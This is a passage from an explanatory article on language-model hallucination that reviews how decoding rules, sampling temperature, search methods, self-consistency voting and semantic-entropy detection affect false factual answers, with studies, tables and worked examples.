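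An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. A few points is a large difference when the rate is 4.2%. Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol in the first set of figures and about a fifth as often in the second. Both figures returned exactly to their old values, so OpenAI had probably switched between two sets of results.

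Outsiders can't easily tell which set was better. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra contains "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number. A measured rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 200 items and about 0.3 with 5,000.

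Astra's 4.2% can be compared with the Gemini 4 models' 4% only if OpenAI also divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct. For Fable, that method gives 57%, while dividing the same wrong answers by all the questions it was asked gives 12%.

A different kind of test can reverse the order of the companies. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, found at least one factual error in 9% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about news and politics, 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. These were earlier models than Fable 5.2. Longer answers are also more likely to contain at least one error. If each claim independently had a 3% chance of being false, an answer with three claims would contain an error 9% of the time, and one with 17 claims 40% of the time. Claude's 41% may therefore partly reflect the length of its answers.

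### Asking the same question repeatedly

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots' answers stay the same from day to day. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers the first ten weeks of the project, when it asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) says there were five models. For the report, fact-checkers annotated the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Some questions were simple factual queries, and others concerned disputed civic topics, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

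Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

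When a chatbot answers a question wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, it was evidently capable of giving the right answer. The change may come from sampling, but the company may also have updated the model, or the chatbot may have used different web pages. Shanahan and his co-authors argued that answers based on outdated information should, by contrast, stay the same.

Repeating the 22 questions daily for ten weeks gives up to 1,540 answers per chatbot, which makes the results for these questions more reliable. The repetition doesn't make the questions more representative, and each still accounts for 4.5% of the test.

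A larger study varied less between attempts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 current models 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every prompt six times under its provider's default settings. From these answers, the researchers calculated how often four attempts at the same prompt would all succeed and how often at least one would. The difference between the two is the share of mixed results:

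| Model | All four right | Mixed | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

Unlucky sampling can explain the mixed results, which are common in the two weakest models, but it can't easily explain GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors, which nearly always recurred. Different models also tended to fail on the same prompts. In one set of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one and rarely failed the other three. An error that so many models share probably comes more from the puzzle than from sampling.

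The study is only indirect evidence about false factual claims, because 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The researchers also chose prompts that earlier models had failed. Some errors resemble the effects of the strong associations that Sun and colleagues described. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise.

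Kelly and colleagues also used Claude Fable 5.2 to check wrong answers for hedges, meaning expressions of doubt or alternative answers. It flagged hedges in 39% of the wrong answers it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. When Gemini 4 Carbon judged the same answers, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%. By either count, most wrong answers from every company contained no hedge. The researchers did not label hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether they are right or wrong.

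## Trials of different rules for choosing the next word

Developers can change a model's decoding rule without retraining it, so they can compare rules to test how much the choice of tokens contributes to false statements. If random draws caused all false statements, greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, would produce none.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Sampling from the full distribution sometimes picks a token that makes no sense, because thousands of improbable tokens together have a noticeable share of the probability. Three common rules remove improbable tokens before the draw and scale up the probabilities of the rest. We can compare the rules by adding two unlikely cities to the Lille example. After "She was born in", the model now gives Lyon 45%, Lille 27%, Nice 18%, Metz 6% and Brest 4%.

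Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) credits top-k to Fan and others, and nucleus sampling to Holtzman and others, who found that greedy decoding and beam search often produce repetitive text. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The top token here has a probability of 45%, so a fraction of 0.1 gives a cutoff of 4.5%. Min-p comes from a 2024 paper by Nguyen and others, listed in the writer Gwern's *‘NN sampling’ directory*.

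| Rule | Lyon | Lille (true) | Nice | Metz | Brest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 45% | 27% | 18% | 6% | 4% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 46.9% | 28.1% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0 |

The rules differ more when the distribution has another shape. If the model gave Lyon 95%, the nucleus and min-p rules would keep only Lyon, while top-k would still keep two cities. If the model gave each of 365 birthdays the same probability, top-k would keep two, the nucleus rule 292 and min-p all 365.

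Like temperature, these rules leave Lyon as the most probable city. They can make the correct city more probable only if they keep it as an option. If the woman had been born in Brest, all three rules would have made the right answer impossible.

### Truth against variety

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had base models continue thousands of sentences and checked whether the names in each continuation appeared in the relevant Wikipedia article. They measured variety as the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten continuations of the same prompt. These are the results for true prompts:

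| Model and rule | Names not in the article | Variety | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 billion parameters, greedy | 20.9% | 0.08 | 15.9% |
| 530 billion, nucleus (p = 0.9) | 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion, greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| 1.3 billion, nucleus (p = 0.9) | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion, factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

Greedy decoding produces the same text all ten times, so it could hardly score above 0.1 for variety. Its low error rate also calls for some caution, because the measure misses false sentences that contain no names. For example, when the prompt contained the claim that drinking too much alcohol prevents cancer, the largest model under greedy decoding generated the same claim about red meat, sugar and fat.

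Factual-nucleus sampling, in the last row, is a compromise that Lee and his co-authors designed. They suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence, when fewer words can still make it true. The rule therefore shrinks the nucleus with each token t and resets it at the start of the next sentence:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here λ sets how fast the nucleus shrinks and ω is its lower limit. With the table's settings (p = 0.9, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3), the nucleus is 0.9 for the first token of "She was born in Lyon" and 0.59 for the fifth, the city. Only Lyon and Lille would remain as candidates for the city. The rule brought the error rate close to that of greedy decoding, with about eleven times the variety. But it assumes that the risky word comes late, which is false for a sentence such as "Lyon was her birthplace."

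In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off in lists. They asked models for 25 answers to questions that have at most 15 correct answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and classified each item as correct, repeated or false. As they raised the temperature of Pythia-12B, an open base model, it repeated itself less but listed more false items and fewer correct ones. Nucleus sampling had the same effect.

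The trade-off between repetition and false items comes partly from the task, since a model that has run out of correct colours and must fill 25 lines can only repeat itself or add something false. False items are more harmful because a reader notices at once that a list contains "blue" six times, but has to look up a plausible wrong name. Sampling also produces fewer correct items. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that it skips facts the model is only moderately sure of, since it misses a token with a probability of 51% almost half the time, while greedy decoding always picks it.

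### Temperature and factual accuracy

Sampling can be less accurate than greedy decoding, and the size of the loss depends on how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next words. Recent measurements range from a large loss to none.

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found the largest effect. For each model and dataset, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each one ten times at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Accuracy fell steadily for all five models, and small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But this design can only reveal losses, because it excludes questions like the one about Lille, which greedy decoding always gets wrong and sampling sometimes gets right. Temperatures above 1 also make the distribution flatter than the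 one the model learned.

A fairer comparison uses all the questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran four recent open models at temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about rare facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. The share of replies that gave every documented answer changed by less than half a percentage point between the two temperatures. At either temperature, between 23% and 30% of replies failed completely, a category that includes "I don't know" as well as falsehoods.

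The change may have been so small because the models put nearly all their probability on one answer, as one would expect after assistant training, so changing the temperature had little effect. Or sampling may have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Both explanations are consistent with the averages.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on questions about documents in the prompt. Some questions asked about people or things the documents never mention, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the combinations, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%.

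Roig concludes that temperature 0 can increase fabrication for most models. The 53% doesn't support this, because one of the three higher settings would come first about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. The differences between temperatures were also small. With the shortest documents, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by about 2 points in overall accuracy, while the best and worst models differed by more than 70.

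Roig's evidence on endless loops is stronger. With long documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. In GLM 4.7, such failures were 48 times as common at temperature 0, though still below 3% of answers. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) cannot leave a loop once repetition becomes the most probable continuation.

Two smaller tests also found that temperature had little effect. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to a reference answer changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, though the older Falcon-7B fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents and detected an average of 2.48 hallucinations at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The standard deviation was larger than the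 average at both temperatures, so the apparent improvement may be noise.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Joshi and colleagues explain that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which other requests they process at the same time. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can make the model choose "butter" and continue the text from that word instead.

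### Contrasting a model's layers

Temperature and the cutoff rules all use the final distribution. *DoLa* (2023), by Chuang and others, also uses the distribution that the model would have produced at an earlier layer. The reasoning is that later layers contribute more of the factual knowledge, so a token that gains probability between the two layers deserves more weight. In simplified form, each token's score is

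score = ln p(final layer) − ln p(earlier layer)

and the program considers only tokens that the final layer already finds fairly probable. Suppose an earlier layer gives Lyon 50% and Lille 9%, and the final layer gives them 45% and 27%. Lyon scores ln(45/50) = −0.11 and Lille scores ln(27/9) = 1.10, so Lille wins if no other city gained as much.

This rule can therefore choose the true answer where greedy decoding cannot. The paper's full title states that the method improves factuality. Such an improvement would suggest failed recall, because the model must have held information that its final ranking did not reflect. But a late gain in probability doesn't prove that an answer is true. If the later layers had strengthened a false association with Nice, the same formula would favour Nice.

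### The most probable text

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a user asks who wrote an obscure book. The model assigns a probability of 60% to the first name Jean and 40% to Marie. After "Jean", it assigns 40% to Dubois, 30% to Martin and 30% to Petit. After "Marie", it assigns 90% to Laurent and 10% to Blanc. Greedy decoding writes "Jean Dubois", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, although "Marie Laurent" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

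Beam search with a width of two keeps both first names, extends them to all five full names and keeps the two most probable, "Marie Laurent" (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) and "Jean Dubois". It then returns "Marie Laurent". A wider beam searches more of the possible texts, so one might expect better results.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this expectation on machine translation. They wrote a program that was guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It explored one partial translation after another and dropped each as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete translation so far. This is safe because adding a token can only lower a text's probability. They applied it to 2,169 English sentences and scored the German output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

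| Search method | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable output was an empty one. This can happen even when an empty output has a probability of only 0.1%. If each token in a 20-token translation has a probability of 60%, the whole translation has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. Sampling would still produce an empty output only about once in a thousand attempts, and would usually produce one of the thousands of reasonable translations that share most of the remaining probability.

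The translation systems therefore worked well partly because their search was poor. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that quality peaked at a beam width of 10 and that wider beams made translations too short. Exact search had problems besides length. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided each translation's log-probability by its length, exact search produced translations of about the right length, but they scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. In one example from *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), a translation model ranked the empty output first and the best translation tenth.

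These were small models for a single task, and a larger one in Stahlberg and Byrne's study gave the empty output the highest probability for only 25.8% of sentences. The underlying problem also applies to factual answers, because the probability of one answer can be divided among several wordings. Suppose the correct answer is Lille, and a model gives it 50%, divided among ten wordings with 5% each, but gives Lyon 30% in a single wording. A search for the most probable text would then return Lyon, even though Lille is the more probable answer. And if the model gives Lyon a higher total probability than Lille, even a perfect search for the most probable answer will return Lyon.

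### Sharpening whole texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a rule between sampling and exact search. It draws whole texts at random with probabilities proportional to p(text)^α, where α is greater than 1, so it favours probable texts without always choosing the most probable one.

Low temperature looks like the same thing, since it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. But it does so one step at a time, using only the total probability of everything that could follow each token. For the five possible authors, the two methods give different results with T = 0.5 and α = 2:

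| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Whole-text power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Laurent | 36% | 30.4% | 51.1% |
| Jean Dubois | 24% | 32.6% | 22.7% |
| Jean Martin | 18% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Jean Petit | 18% | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Marie Blanc | 4% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Low temperature makes "Jean" more likely because it is the more probable first name, and so makes the most probable full name, "Marie Laurent", less likely. The power distribution is based on the probabilities of full names. At α = 4, the value Karan and Du used, it raises the probability of "Marie Laurent" to 76%, while the corresponding temperature of 0.25 lowers it to 16%.

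Nobody can list every long text to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts the new version with a probability of

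   min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

   where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

Suppose α = 2, and the model proposes full names by ordinary sampling. The formula then reduces to p(new)/p(old). The program always accepts a change from "Jean Dubois" to "Marie Laurent", because 0.36/0.24 is more than 1, and accepts the reverse change with probability 2/3. Unlike the basic loop, this procedure can replace a token after the model has continued from it.

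Karan and Du compared the method with reinforcement learning on maths problems. For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shares of correct answers were:

| Method | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

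Low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained in maths. Power sampling adds the rest, but it generated about 8.8 times as many tokens for answers averaging 679 tokens. This multiple grows with answer length, and by the same formula a 2,000-token answer would need about 26 times as many. Later versions need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a method that is 7 to 40 times as fast and did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on the few points where the model is uncertain, since the two distributions differ mainly there.

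An independent test was less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that power sampling raised accuracy on the same maths set by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but brought no consistent gain on harder competition problems. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

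All these tests measure reasoning, and there is little reason to expect the same gains in factual recall. When the answer is a single token, sampling from the power distribution is the same as sampling at low temperature, so Lyon stays ahead of Lille. In a longer biography, sharpening favours whichever city leads to the most predictable details, true or not. It also lowers the relative weight of answers that can be worded in many ways. In the earlier example, Lille's ten wordings have a total probability of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 for Lyon, but squaring gives Lille a total weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 and Lyon a weight of 0.3² = 0.09.

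### Errors that remain without random draws

Lee and colleagues found that about a fifth of the names in the largest model's continuations were still wrong under greedy decoding. Some of these errors were mix-ups between similar names, as when the model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Others were inventions, such as a claim that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. Ivgi and colleagues used greedy decoding for most of their tests, and their models still listed manga by an artist who does not exist. In the snowballing study, neither temperature nor beam search changed the overall share of wrong answers much.

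Random draws therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They do contribute, at least in older base models, where nucleus sampling raised the share of wrong names by about 12 percentage points. Additional training had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model on Wikipedia, putting the article's title in front of each sentence and counting only the second half of each sentence towards the training penalty. Its error rate under nucleus sampling fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, below the original model's rate under greedy decoding.

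The persistence of errors is evidence against the commitment theory's claim that errors start with unlucky draws, but not against its claim that models fit later text to what they have already written. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much changing a few tokens can affect accuracy. They had a 4-billion-parameter base model attempt 120 competition problems, but took the next token from a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%.

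Part of that gain came from the opening word, since forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. When the researchers kept this opening but replaced the random draw at the points of disagreement with the base model's own most probable token, accuracy rose only 1.5 percentage points, to 14.7%. Using the trained model's token there instead added another 3.7 percentage points.

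## Trials of drawing several answers and comparing them

A program can have the model answer the same question several times and compare the answers. It can then return the most common answer, or treat disagreement as a sign that the answers are guesses.

### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced a vote for problems that take several steps of reasoning. The model samples m chains of reasoning. The program reads the final answer aᵢ from each one, ignores the rest of the text and returns

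argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if attempt i ended with answer a, and 0 otherwise, so the formula picks the answer with the most votes. Wang and co-authors expected this to work because several sound lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a maths problem 30% of the time and each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A single attempt is usually wrong, but a vote over 40 attempts picks the right answer about nine times in ten.

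The researchers drew 40 samples per question and compared the vote with greedy decoding. For Google's PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Greedy decoding | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
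| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 79.0% | 80.7% |

A 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on the school maths problems. Weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text made the method much worse, reducing PaLM's accuracy on those problems to 59.9%. This fits the evidence from machine translation that the most probable text is often poor.

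Voting is less useful for recalling a fact, because many of a model's wrong answers may be the same. In the Lille example, a single sample gives Lyon 50% of the time and Lille, the correct city, 30% of the time. Lille wins a vote over ten samples outright only about 16% of the time, and a vote over 40 samples about 6% of the time. If ten samples split into five for Lyon, three for Lille and two for Nice, the vote returns Lyon and the program discards the three correct answers.

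### Measuring disagreement between meanings

The same ten samples also show that the model's answer is doubtful. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement:

1. The model samples several answers to one question, ten in most of their tests.
2. A program sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning.
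3. The program estimates the probability of each group and computes the entropy over groups:

   H = −Σ p(group) ln p(group)

For the 5–3–2 split, H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. A system that treated anything above 0.5 as doubtful, for example, would flag the answer "Lyon" but could not identify Lille as the right one.

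The grouping step is needed because a model can be uncertain about wording when it is certain about the answer. The entropy over complete texts has two parts:

H(text) = H(group) + Σ p(group) × H(wording | group)

Suppose the model begins with "She was born in" 60% of the time and "Her birthplace was" 40% of the time, whichever city follows. The choice of opening adds 0.67 nats, which raises the entropy over texts from 1.03 to 1.70. Now suppose another model always answers Lille but has ten equally likely ways of writing it. Its entropy over groups is 0, but its entropy over texts is 2.30, which makes it look less certain than the first model, which divides its answers among three cities.

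Entropy measured over single tokens can also be too high, because different tokens can lead to the same answer. In an example from Yeom and colleagues where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the tokens "Saint", "C" and "St" contribute 0.86 nats to the entropy if a program counts them separately, but only 0.35 if it counts them as one answer.

Farquhar and his co-authors treated two answers as having the same meaning, and grouped them together, only if each entailed the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the second doesn't entail the first, so these answers go into different groups. The researchers had GPT-3.5 judge entailment, and included the question in the comparison so that the one-word answer "Lyon" could match a full sentence.

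This test can be too strict. When a Llama 2 model answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave October 1, 1998. The program put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. The choice of entailment model can also change the groups. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detection methods, keeps the two-way test but uses a different entailment model from some earlier versions.

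There are two ways to estimate a group's probability. If the program can read token probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the sampled texts in the group, after adjusting for their length. Otherwise it uses the share of samples in the group, as in the Lille calculation. Farquhar and his co-authors found that the two methods performed about equally well.

They tested the method on six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of questions. The main score was the AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

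| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy over groups (semantic entropy) | 0.790 |
| Showing the model its own samples and asking whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over texts | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.687 |

The method works best on wrong answers that change from one random draw to the next, which these researchers call confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, for errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects.) When asked what the protein STARD10 does, a Llama 2 model gave it a role in cell movement in one sample, genetic recombination in another and fat metabolism in a third. The success of semantic entropy suggests that errors that vary like this were common in the chat models of 2023.

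### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can decline to answer whenever the samples disagree too much. Farquhar and his co-authors measured accuracy on the remaining questions for every possible cutoff, and semantic entropy beat the other methods on this measure too.

The size of the gain varies widely between models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) had three open models answer financial questions and then sampled eight more answers to each question. The last column follows from the other figures:

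| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Unanimous answers | Unanimous and wrong | Accuracy on unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 36% | 5% | about 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.9% | 82% | 19% | about 77% |

If Llama gave only its unanimous answers, its accuracy would rise by about 26 percentage points, but it would leave 64% of the questions unanswered. Qwen would gain only about 7 points, because nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers were unanimous. The third model, Gemma 2 9B, gave unanimous wrong answers to 14% of questions.

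The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a nucleus threshold of 0.8, may have hidden some of the model's uncertainty. If a one-token answer has a probability of at least 80% after the temperature adjustment, this threshold removes every alternative, so all eight samples must agree.

Drawing two samples can be enough to make the answers a recent commercial model gives more accurate. In the experiment by Kalai and his co-authors, Gemini 3 Pro abstained if its two answers disagreed. About 87% of the answers it still gave were right, compared with about 72% without this rule.

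### Splitting long answers into claims

A program has to compare two biographies of the same person in smaller pieces, because the full texts almost never have the same meaning. One may cover her family and the other her career.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared sentences. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then sampled 20 more passages for each subject. For every sentence in the original passage, another model judged whether each sampled passage supported it. The sentence's score was

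S = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

where N is the number of sampled passages and xₙ is 0 if passage n supports the sentence, 1 if it does not and 0.5 if the judgement is unclear. If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support "She was born in Lyon", the score is 0.75.

People had checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. Each method's score was the share of its flagged sentences that contained an error, averaged over different cutoffs. Random flagging scored 73%, GPT-3's own token probabilities 83% to 88%, and SelfCheckGPT 93%. SelfCheckGPT's advantage was larger on the harder task of finding the accurate sentences, where random selection scored 27%, average token probability 54%, and SelfCheckGPT 67%.

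Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. The correlation between the method's scores for whole passages and human ratings was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. The passages had about eight sentences each, so 20 samples required about 160 judgements per passage, compared with about 32 for four samples. A small model trained to detect contradictions did almost as well as the larger judge, scoring 92.5% at finding sentences with errors.

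Because a sentence can mix true and false statements, Farquhar and his co-authors also tested individual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the program computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. The average entropy across a claim's questions identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

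Long answers also cause a problem that the commitment theory predicts. Once "Lyon" is in the text, the invented model is almost certain to write "Rhône", so if a program resamples only the river, nearly all the samples will agree. Chakrabarti found a similar pattern in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. There were 10,900 of these later claims and only 2,858 first ones, so the warning signal was weaker for most of the errors. Asking about each claim in a new conversation might restore some of the uncertainty, because the earlier false claim would no longer be in the prompt.

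### Reading uncertainty from a single answer

Semantic entropy usually needs five to ten answers to every question, which multiplies the computation by about the same factor. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, senior author of the paper Farquhar led, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, but it would be a large expense for a chatbot with a billion users.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to predict semantic entropy from the language model's internal values for a single answer. They first sampled ten answers to each training question, computed the semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the probability of the "high" label from a list of internal values. This training doesn't require knowing the right answers. Once trained, the probe adds almost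 no computation.

The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. They worked almost as well on the values at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore decline a question without generating an answer.

To check that the probe was measuring uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage from which it could easily work out each answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although none of its training questions had included such a passage.

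On new sets of questions, these probes detected wrong answers better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right, by an average of 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. They did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and they share its weakness. Even a probe that perfectly predicted disagreement between samples would give a low score to a false answer that every sample repeats.

### False answers that every sample repeats

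If the model gave Lyon a probability of 99%, ten samples would all be Lyon about 90% of the time. The vote would then be unanimous and the entropy zero, as they would be for a fact the model had learned correctly. Farquhar acknowledged the problem in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of his paper: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The high-certainty errors that Simhi and her colleagues found inside models are of this kind.

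Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the greedy answer. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the total.

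Tan and colleagues then tested detection methods on the two kinds of error separately. These are the ranges of AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
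| A probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy scored so low largely because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can look less certain than these errors, which is how a score can fall below 0.5. The results for the other methods are more informative because those methods don't compare samples. The probe could still distinguish many self-consistent errors from right answers using the model's internal values, but it needs labelled examples and did worse on a set of questions it had not been trained on.

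Assistant training, which makes outputs less varied, seems to make the problem worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted an error as high-confidence if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061. The exact increase is uncertain, partly because the paper reports 1,768 errors for one model in one table and 924 in another. Some of the increase also came from the chat format, but three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors as their base versions when both received the same plain prompts.

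Huang and colleagues then drew ten more answers to each question on which a tuned model had made a high-confidence error. In 68.4% of cases, the model repeated its false answer every time. That figure doesn't apply to errors in general, since high-confidence errors were only about a tenth of the tuned models' errors.

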